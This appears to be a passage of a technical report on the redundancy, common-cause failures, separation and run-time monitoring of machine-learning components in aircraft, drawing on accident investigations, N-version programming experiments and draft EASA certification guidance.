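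If one in ten of each sensor's failures has a cause that affects all three sensors, the vote fails with a probability of about 0.00001. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor with the same weakness would hardly reduce that probability.

An Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board, after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors failed together. According to the final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA (2010), staff had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the climb, leaving both stuck at similar angles. The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate its automatic stall protection, which did not activate. The third sensor still moved freely, but the voting logic rejected its correct readings because the other two sensors agreed.

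### Common-mode analysis

Safety engineers look for shared causes using common-mode analysis, a method described in ARP4761, the aviation industry's guidelines for aircraft safety assessment. They start with the fault tree and find every event that requires several failures at once, because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of those failures. For each event, they go through a checklist of things that the supposedly independent parts might share, such as requirements, suppliers, software, calibration, maintenance staff and power. If they find a shared item, they remove it, show that it cannot cause a joint failure, or add it to the tree as a single event with its own probability. They physically separate the parts to keep damage from spreading from one to another.

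The table applies the method to two sign detectors.

| Shared item | How both detectors could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Both teams work from a list that omits one design of sign | Independent review of the list |
| Training images | None of the images shows a half-buried sign | Separate collections of images |
| Starting weights | Both teams adapt the same publicly available network | Networks with different origins |
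| Camera | The lens is dirty or the image freezes | Another camera or another kind of sensor |
| Maintenance | One technician calibrates both cameras wrongly | Different staff or different days |

Delseny and colleagues give a similar list of ways to make learned components dissimilar: different training data, types of model, software frameworks, sensor chains or hardware. Each guards against different failures; separate hardware, for instance, protects against a faulty processor but not against a gap in the training data. The researchers leave open whether a safe system can rely on dissimilar learned components, and how to assess their dissimilarity.

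Independence is harder to assess for neural networks than for ordinary designs because nobody can list what a network has learned. An engineer can see that two circuits contain the same chip, but two networks may both rely on the red background of a sign without any record of this in their design documents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one of them at a time. This flight-control function was conventional software that pushed the nose down if the angle of attack was high while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up.

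Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the left angle-of-attack sensor, a replacement, read about 21 degrees too high because of an earlier calibration error. The flight-control software MCAS responded to the false angle by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the committee listed the software's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019) states that the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3.

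Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault on both flights. It would not have shown which sensor was wrong, but MCAS could have stopped without that information. The revised software that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020 compares the sensors and keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by too much.

Boeing had accepted a single sensor partly because it rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as no worse than major, assuming that the pilots would recognise and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the same false angle also set off the stall warning and disturbed the airspeed and altitude displays on the captain's side. The pilots were therefore not an independent backup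 for MCAS, because the fault that triggered it also made their task harder.

The sign detector's minor rating depends on the pilots also looking out for signs, but low sun and heavy snow can hide a sign from both the pilots and the camera. The alert may then be missing when the pilots most need it.

### Programs that different people wrote

In the 1970s, researchers proposed extending redundancy from sensors to software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

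Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the task with one another. Each program checked simulated radar points against 15 mainly geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and produced 241 true-or-false results. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any result differed from that of a well-tested reference program.

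Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a particular program from the University of California, Irvine, failed too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together at all.

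About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had helped to correct.

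The experiment covered one small task, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson disputed their accounts in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, however, reported that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent the faults that cause correlated failures.

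Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Of these attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
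| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Most of the agents' joint failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25, but a circle of radius 2 can contain them. Programs with this fault would therefore wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3.

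Changing the programming language or the agent did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs combined programs from different agents or in different languages.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once per million inputs.

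Voting worked well against faults that only one program had. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. But when two programs in a group shared a fault, they outvoted the third. Choosing a better developer would have helped more than voting, because all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent passed every test.

### Errors that learned models share

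Networks trained on the same images have even more in common than programs written from the same specification. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) compared two types of network for recognising handwritten digits on 10,000 test images. The simpler network got 160 images wrong and the convolutional network 42. Both gave the same wrong digit on 19 images, whereas independent errors would have produced at most about 0.7 such cases on average. These 19 cases alone imply a correlation of at least 0.23 between the two networks' errors.

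Comparing the two outputs would therefore catch 23 of the convolutional network's 42 errors and miss the other 19. It would also leave 158 images without an answer because the networks disagreed, although the convolutional network was right about most of them.

Doran and Reif also split the 60,000 training images between two networks of the same design. Individually, the networks classified 99.42 and 99.56 per cent of the test images correctly, and adding their scores gave 99.57 per cent. A single network trained on all the images reached 99.58 per cent. Separate training data may make the networks' errors less alike, but if the number of images is fixed, each network has fewer to learn from.

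Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, examined three things that models may share. They first trained different types of model on the same data. On small colour photographs, two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, as did two methods based on decision trees. The convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other types of model. Correlations were more widespread among language models that classified financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar underlying design.

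They then trained eight models to predict house prices, leaving out a different feature each time. All the models' errors were moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among four models that still had the most informative features, location and income. Giving two channels different sets of features therefore does little to reduce the correlation between their errors if both still depend on the same few important features.

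The third comparison concerned foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Image models built on the same foundation tended to do well or badly together across different tasks. This is weaker evidence of joint failure because it compares average error rates on different datasets, not whether two models fail on the same image. Still, the result suggests that a poor foundation can weaken several systems at once.

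Li and colleagues deliberately used small training sets and did not try to make the models as accurate as possible, so the strength of the correlations may differ in a finished product. For classifiers, they measured association with φK, whose values cannot simply replace ρ in the joint-failure formula. Their results are more useful for showing which design choices matter than for calculating a failure probability. Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that language models' errors have become more alike as the models have become more capable.

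### Two networks behind one camera

Even if two networks never made the same mistake on a good image, they could still fail together if both received a bad one. Let c be the probability that an undetected camera fault hides the sign from both networks, and let p be the probability that each network misses the sign through its own error. If those errors are independent,

P(both miss) = c + (1 − c) × p².

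Suppose each network misses a sign with probability p = 0.0002, and the camera fails without warning on one approach in 10,000. A system with one network then misses the sign with a probability of about 0.0003. Adding a second network reduces this to about 0.0001, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the camera. The second network makes a miss caused by network errors 5,000 times less likely, but the whole system is only three times safer.

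The formula treats a camera fault as if it always hid the sign. A fouled lens, as in the single-channel example, would still leave each network some chance of finding the sign. But both networks would do worse on the same approaches, so their failures would still be correlated.

A second camera helps when a fault affects only one camera, such as a failed connector or an insect on the lens, but not when snow covers both lenses. Radar or a stored map of sign positions would have different weaknesses. The map would work in low sun but could fail if someone falsified the satellite signals the aircraft uses to find its position. Using different types of input also gives some protection against attack, because a sticker that causes both image networks to misclassify a sign does not change the map.

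### The runway sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that detects airport signs with a forward-facing camera and can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, much like the system Pai studies. It uses two networks and could meet assurance level C even though each network needs to meet only level D. The aircraft-development guidelines ARP4754 allow this kind of reduction for ordinary components if they are sufficiently independent.

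One of the two networks is YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in a single stage, and the other is Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Different people developed them, using different software and training images from different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different programming languages and hardware. A safety monitor compares the class and box that each network reports, and marks the output as invalid if the networks disagree.

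The monitor accepts two boxes if the area they share is at least 32 per cent of the area they cover together, compared with 70 per cent in the earlier runway-detection test. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this loose limit to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. Two boxes of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width, because they share one third of the area they cover together.

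The design protects well against an error that only one network makes. If one network reads a sign correctly and the other does not, the monitor marks the output as invalid. But if both miss the sign, their outputs match and the monitor does not detect the error.

Both networks could plausibly miss the same input despite their differences. They receive images from the same camera, which the study excludes because developers can certify cameras by conventional methods. Those methods cover electronic faults but do not prevent sun glare in the lens. Both networks were also trained on synthetic images of the same three airports, under the same weather conditions and at the same times of day. Those times include morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk but not night, so both networks could share that gap.

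Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the two networks' boxes matched, with an average overlap of 0.66, but not how often both networks were wrong. They interpret the distribution of overlaps as consistent with the networks' dissimilar design. But boxes can differ even when both networks have found the right sign, so the overlap is weak evidence about joint errors. Counting joint errors would have taken little extra work, since both networks had to process the same test images anyway.

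The missing count matters because the redundancy also replaces other evidence. The study examined 23 additional objectives for level C, and its justification for five of them relied on the two-network architecture. These five include tracing the network's behaviour to requirements and showing that the tests cover its structure, neither of which is practical for a neural network. If the two networks' errors are strongly correlated, this justification is much weaker.

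EASA is more cautious in its concept paper. Under MOC-SA-01-1, applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items inside a learned component, though the agency plans to revisit this restriction as experience grows. Whether the restriction rules out the sign classifier depends on where one draws the component's boundary. If the two networks and the monitor form a single learned component, both networks would need level C.

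If each network counts as a separate component, it is less clear whether two components at level D can support a function at level C. The paper allows a safety analysis to assign different levels to learned components in the same system, but it does not expressly allow this combination, so the developers would need to settle the question with the agency.

Either way, they would still have to address MOC-SA-01-9, in which EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to make sure that they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. Different programmers, simulators and network designs give good reason to hope for uncorrelated errors, but they are evidence about development, while EASA's check concerns the errors themselves.

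### Measuring joint failures

To measure how correlated the channels' failures are, developers have to run both channels on the same inputs and record which channels fail on each input. For two sign detectors, the inputs could be 10,000 independent approaches to signs.

| | B confirms the sign | B misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A confirms the sign | 9,955 | 25 |
| A misses the sign | 15 | 5 |

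A misses 20 signs and B misses 30. If their misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 20 × 30 / 10,000 = 0.06, but there are five, or 83 times as many. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for software, in which 1 means independence. For two channels with different failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂, the correlation is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

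which is 0.20 here. Five events are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate of joint misses could reasonably be anywhere from about 2 to 12 per 10,000 approaches.

If the test finds no joint misses, the developers can only set an upper limit on the probability of one. To be 95 per cent confident that this probability is below q, they need about 3/q independent approaches without a joint miss. A limit of 0.00001 takes 300,000 approaches. Two channels that each miss with probability 0.0001 would have a joint-miss probability of 0.00000001 if they fail independently, and confirming that value would take 300 million approaches.

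Butler and Finelli show how a shorter test can mislead. Suppose each of three program versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely produce no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence in moderately reliable systems but can never establish it at the failure rates that the most critical functions require.

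For the sign detector, developers can avoid the problem by treating the two channels as one system and measuring how often it fails. They can directly test the objective of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations, and the measured failure rate includes the effect of any correlation between the channels, provided that the test inputs represent real operations.

Developers can also test for joint failures in the conditions where they are most likely. In the earlier example with low sun, 400 randomly chosen approaches would contain about two joint misses, while 400 approaches in low sun would contain about 100. Multiplying the rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs, and adding the results, gives the overall rate with far less data. Developers can test faults in the same way, by feeding frozen, dark or blurred frames to both networks at once and counting how often neither finds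 the sign. These tests cover only the conditions and faults that someone thought to include, so any other cause will appear only by chance in random tests, or later in service.

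## Separation: keeping a fault from spreading

Two sign detectors can fail together because low sun dazzles both cameras, or because an electrical fault in one damages the other. Separation helps only in the second case, so it contributes to independence but does not guarantee it.

### Cables, power and compartments

The simplest form of separation is distance. Designers route the cables of redundant channels along different sides of the fuselage. They also feed the channels from different power supplies and put barriers between them.

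A shared power supply is an easily overlooked way for a fault to spread. *AVD* (2026) describes a remotely operated wheelchair in which a surge of current into the motor could pull down the supply voltage and shut off the main computer. The prototype lacks the separate supplies that a version for everyday use would have. In one test, a sensor dropped out while the others kept working, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence that the sensor channels are independent, because they share power and a computer.

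United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. The systems were isolated from one another, but their lines ran close together in the tail. On 19 July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine burst. Fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the force of the failure broke the line of the third. The crash landing killed 111 people.

Engineers look for such weaknesses with two methods, which together with common-mode analysis make up the common-cause analysis in ARP4761. In zonal safety analysis, they go through the aircraft compartment by compartment, checking that the equipment follows the installation rules and considering how each item could affect its neighbours. For example, a hose may leak onto a connector, a wire may overheat, or a technician may plug a cable into the wrong socket. In particular-risk analysis, they start with a single event,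 such as a burst engine or tyre, a bird strike or a fire, and trace everything it could damage in any compartment.

Suppose an aircraft has two sign cameras side by side in the nose. A zonal analysis might show that both cables run beneath the same hydraulic hose, which is easy to fix. A particular-risk analysis would show that one large bird could break both cameras. Moving one camera to the tail fin solves that problem, but signs look smaller from there and the network needs training images taken from the new position.

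### Sharing a computer

In older airliners, most functions had their own computer. Newer ones save weight and power by running many functions on shared computers, which is called integrated modular avionics. DO-297 gives guidance on developing such systems, and ARINC 653 specifies the services the operating system provides to programs. Each program runs in a partition with its own memory area and time slots. The processor blocks any attempt by a program to write outside its memory area. The time slots follow a fixed schedule, such as this invented one for a computer that handles ten images per second.

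| Milliseconds in each cycle | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0–60 | Sign detector |
| 60–80 | Braking controller |
| 80–90 | Cockpit warnings |
| 90–100 | Spare |

The detector usually needs 45 milliseconds per image, but a cluttered image might take 75. Without time partitioning, the braking controller might then have to wait for the detector and start 15 milliseconds late. With partitioning, the operating system suspends the detector at 60 milliseconds and the controller starts on time. The detector resumes in the next cycle and finishes 115 milliseconds after it began.

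This protects the controller but not the detector. If every image takes 75 milliseconds, the detector falls another 15 milliseconds behind in each cycle, and after four images it is a full slot behind unless it discards some. The controller also has to check whether the latest result is new. Here, it comes from the previous image and is 115 milliseconds old when the controller's slot begins, instead of the usual 15. An ARINC 653 port can mark a message as out of date once it passes a set age, so a limit of 100 milliseconds would flag this result.

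Partitioning is convenient for learned components because developers may retrain a network many times. If the partitions hold, developers can replace the network without repeating every test of the braking controller. Partitions are harder to guarantee on a processor with several cores, because programs on different cores can slow one another down by competing for the same memory, and neural networks move a great deal of data.

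### Networks and intruders

Data networks can limit messages in a similar way. On ARINC 664, the network in airliners such as the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787, each stream of messages has one sender, a fixed list of receivers and a maximum rate. If a faulty camera computer transmits without pause, the switches discard the excess and the other streams still get through.

Unlike a fault, an intruder looks for a way around such limits, so designers separate the networks for flight control, airline administration and passenger entertainment and restrict the traffic between them. For example, a seat-back map needs the aircraft's position but doesn't need to send anything to the navigation system, so that connection can be one-way. The 787's design linked these networks more closely than those of earlier airliners, so in 2008 the FAA issued special conditions that required Boeing to protect the flight-control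 and administration networks against access from the passenger network.

Isolation can also replace other protections, but only while the system stays isolated. The wheelchair's control link has no authentication, which the researchers consider acceptable only on an isolated, trusted connection. Outside the laboratory, it would need encryption and a new credential for each session. Network separation does not protect against a sticker on a sign or a false satellite signal, because these reach the system through sensors that have to be open to the outside world.

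### Freedom from interference in cars

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls what partitioning achieves *freedom from interference*, meaning that no cascading failure between elements could violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires that no common-cause failure could do so. Two sign detectors can be free from interference but not independent if low sun dazzles both at once.

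ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. If emergency-braking software shares a computer with a music player, the manufacturer must either develop both to the ASIL of the braking software or show that the player cannot interfere with it. The standard distinguishes interference through timing, memory and the exchange of information. For example, the player might use up the processor's time, overwrite the braking software's data, or flood a connection that both use.

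### A valid message with a wrong answer

Suppose all these measures work perfectly, and the sign detector has its own camera, power supply, memory and time slot. The camera then freezes on a frame of an empty taxiway, so the detector reports to the braking controller ten times a second that there is no sign. Each message arrives on time, in the right format and through the permitted port, with a correct checksum (a number that lets the receiver detect changes in transit). The controller therefore accepts the messages, and the aircraft rolls past a No Entry sign.

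The separation mechanisms have all worked as intended, because they govern how a message travels and here only its content is wrong. Closing the interface would stop the error but make the detector useless. The false angle-of-attack readings on Qantas Flight 72 likewise reached the flight-control computers through the normal connection and were marked as valid. To stop such errors, a system has to check either the content of the message or what the aircraft is about to do as a result.

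### A simpler function in reserve

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the aircraft while a complex function, such as a neural network, is in control. If the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit, a simpler function takes over. Developers can verify the monitor and the simpler function by conventional methods, so they do not have to prove that the network is always right. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed that design for testing new controllers safely and updating controllers while they are running.

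Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a version from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace for an aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network. It works in five steps:

1. The network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the steering follows that estimate.
2. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means, using satellite navigation, image processing that looks for the painted line, and inertial sensors.
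3. A selector chooses the monitor with the most trustworthy estimate.
4. A further program predicts where the aircraft would come to rest and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt.
5. After an intervention, another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume.

To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the sequence can work but not how often it does.

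### Switching in time

The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. For an aircraft that has to stop before a line, the remaining distance must be greater than

v × t + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the speed, t is the total delay before the brakes take hold, a is the deceleration and e is the largest error in the measured distance. The delay includes the interval between two checks, because the aircraft may pass the critical point just after one of them.

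At 30 knots, with a delay of 0.7 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and an error of 3 metres, the aircraft needs about 34 metres to stop: 10.8 for the delay, 19.8 for braking and 3 for the error. On a wet surface that halves the deceleration, it needs about 53 metres. A monitor set for dry tarmac would then switch 20 metres too late, even if it and the backup both worked as specified. At 15 knots on a dry surface, the aircraft needs only 13 metres. An order to slow down is therefore useful in Cofer's design because it gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates and avoids some unnecessary stops.

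An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the condition has to be more general. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a function h that is positive inside the permitted region and negative outside it. A computer simulates the backup manoeuvre many times a second, each time starting from the aircraft's current state and covering the next T seconds. The backup can still succeed if h never becomes negative along the simulated path and the path ends in a state where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The condition is H ≥ 0, where H is the smallest margin in that calculation.

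Their system, Guardrails, blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βH)

With β = 2, the backup's share λ is 0.02 at a margin of 2, 0.37 at a margin of 0.5, and 1 at the limit.

In September 2024 the researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system enforced limits on altitude, position and acceleration, often while the pilot was deliberately trying to break them. In one test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to cross each in turn.

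Guardrails completed all 14 scenarios, but the acceleration overshot its limits by fractions of a g, because the system limited only the commands and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in its model. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The flights are strong evidence that a timely takeover works in a fast aircraft. However, the unsafe commands came from a human pilot rather than a neural network, and the flights did not test a false altitude reading.

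Choosing the backup can be harder than designing the switch to it. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that safety assurance in aviation relies on handing control to a human when automation fails. With fewer pilots on board, other automation would have to take over. If the backup can do everything the network does, the aircraft may not need the network. A less capable backup is acceptable only if the aircraft can tolerate its limitations for as long as the backup is in control.

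### Which sensors the monitor should use

A monitor can approve an unsafe decision if its information about the situation is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its perception is correct. If a monitor relies on the sign detector's frozen camera, it will not flag the decision to continue along the taxiway.

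Giving the monitor its own sensors avoids this shared fault. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) consider a monitor with a separate sensor to detect conditions that the network handles badly. A light sensor, for example, could detect when it is too dark for a network trained on well-lit images. They conclude that such a sensor may add confidence if the developers understand well enough which conditions cause poor performance.

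Shared software can undo the benefit of separation. If the same pre-processing feeds both the network and the monitor, a wrong scaling factor corrupts the inputs to both. Fenn and colleagues warn that developers would then have to raise the pre-processing to the monitor's assurance level or accept a monitor that depends on less trustworthy software.

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, object that a monitor with separate perception would have less information than the system it checks. To check a plan several seconds ahead, the monitor needs a detailed model of the surroundings. If conventional software builds that model, the model will probably be less accurate than the main system's and cause false alarms. If conventional software could build an equally accurate model, the main system could have used it too. If the monitor uses machine learning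 instead, it has the same assurance problem as the main system, and developers will probably spend less effort on the monitor.

A monitor with less information than the system it checks can cause harm. In one example, a car leaves extra room for a cyclist, and a simple lane-keeping monitor steers it back towards the cyclist.

Jha and colleagues would let the monitor use the main system's model, or build its own from much the same sensors and software, and would concentrate on making the model accurate. The system would use the model to predict what each sensor should detect next, and make a small correction when the measurement differs slightly from the prediction. A large difference means that a sensor or its software has made an error, or that something unexpected has happened, and the system has to find out which.

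The proposal uses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 to illustrate the need for a stable model. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A system that predicted from a lasting model would have had a reason to keep that history. The proposal is purely conceptual, with no case study. Also, if the model relies on the same camera, a frozen view of an empty taxiway could keep agreeing with the model's predictions.

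The disagreement is only about monitors that assess complete plans. Jha and colleagues object to these, but they endorse independent monitors for two tasks that don't require the monitor to understand the whole scene: checking that the system is within its operational design domain, and last-second protection such as emergency braking.

Fenn and colleagues report the objection but leave the assessment of the proposed architecture to future work. Their doubts are about run-time assurance in general. To develop the monitor and backup to level A and the learned function only to level C, an applicant would have to meet three conditions:

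- the learned function is at level C or higher, and the design claims no other reduction for it elsewhere
- the monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions
- no failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail

Separation can in principle satisfy the third condition. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether learned functions can meet the first two. The second would require the monitor to detect even the frozen camera. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*. After designing monitors around a network for vision-guided landing, they expect a real safety-critical version to be extremely difficult to achieve, partly because of the monitors, and they recommend neural networks only for the most valuable uses.

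*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that lets the monitor use some of the main system's learned outputs. In a self-driving car, the monitor checks the learned obstacle detector by detecting obstacles from LiDAR data with a conventional algorithm. It may also use the learned lane detector, because neither detector depends on the other. It may not use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, since one fault could then cause errors in both. If the monitor did use such an input, and a fault in it had a 20 per cent chance of spreading to the monitor and a 50 per cent chance of spreading from the obstacle detector to the planning software, the probability that the fault affects the car would rise from zero to 10 per cent.

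They tested the idea in a driving simulator with ten runs per setting. To imitate a missed obstacle, they made the learned driver repeat the actions it had taken on an empty road.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a monitor that ignores lanes | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a monitor that uses the learned lane detector | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

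The lane information removed most of the needless stops, which partly addresses the complaint about false alarms. It helps less with bad inputs, because the same network and sensors detected both lanes and obstacles, and a dirty camera could impair both. If the lane detector then placed an obstacle in the wrong lane, the monitor might only ease off the throttle when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues assume that all sensors work, that the lane detector is right and that obstacles do not move.

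For the sign detector, the choice depends on what the monitor has to check. A monitor that confirms every sign would need vision about as good as the network's, so the objection of Jha and colleagues applies in full. A monitor that only keeps the aircraft out of forbidden areas could use a stored map and satellite navigation instead of a camera, but it could not detect temporary signs.

A false satellite signal could still mislead the map-based monitor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for run-time assurance assume that the monitor's measurement errors are either zero or random. The stopping distance relies on a similar assumption, because its allowance e of 3 metres may cover ordinary position errors, but a spoofer can shift the measured position by far more. The monitor would therefore also need a position source that the spoofer cannot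 affect, such as inertial sensors whose starting position was set before the interference began.

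## What current rules and standards ask of learned components

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a binding aviation rule specific to learned components. Developers work from the ordinary safety rules and several newer texts, most of them unfinished. EASA has published a concept paper as guidance, proposed a first set of rules in the notice NPA 2025-07, and circulated a draft of a broader concept paper. An international industry committee is completing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The FAA settles open questions with each applicant in issue papers.

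| Text | Status in December 2026 | Highest assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airworthiness rules | Binding | A |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | C |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Probably B |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft of June 2026 | Not final |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | C |
| FAA issue papers | Agreed for one project at a time | D in the best-known case |

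### Bad inputs under the ordinary rules

A learned component must meet the same safety rules as any other equipment, and those rules already cover bad inputs. Engineers who certify aviation software examine invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Under DO-178C, developers write robustness tests that feed a program invalid values and simulate failures in incoming data. For an airspeed input, they might test a negative speed, a speed of 5,000 knots and a message that arrives late.

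Developers can also run such tests on a neural network, but each test proves less because reviewers cannot tell from the weights how the network treats similar inputs. A network that handles one black frame correctly might still mishandle a black frame with a few bright pixels.

Structural coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, is also of little use for neural networks. Developers of conventional software measure it because an untested line may contain an undetected fault. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every neuron contributes to every output, so a single test case can produce 100 per cent coverage.

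### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority they have, on a scale separate from the assurance levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it can act while a person supervises, and at level 3 it has full authority. The runway-sign alert would be at level 1. It would move to level 2 if it could apply the brakes itself and the pilots could override it.

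Issue 2 of the concept paper covers levels 1 and 2. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as an extension of conventional development assurance to data and training. The applicant has to show that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough, generalises to new data and is robust. Developers check the training data for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and test the model on independent data. The robustness evidence has to cover small disturbances, noise and adverse conditions. For data outside the design domain, EASA expects the monitoring and fallback measures described earlier under integrity.

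The applicant must also show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft has not changed its behaviour. Such a move can change the output of even the invented sign classifier, s = 8r + 6c − 7. A patch with r = 0.64 and c = 0.34 has s = 0.16 and counts as a sign. If the aircraft's computer rounded both features to one decimal place, s would be −0.4 and the patch would no longer count as a sign, even with every sensor working.

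At first, EASA will accept only models trained beforehand on labelled examples, and only if the learned component contains no items at assurance level A or B. Its reasons are limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. EASA already uses this guidance, which is not legally binding, to write special conditions for individual applicants.

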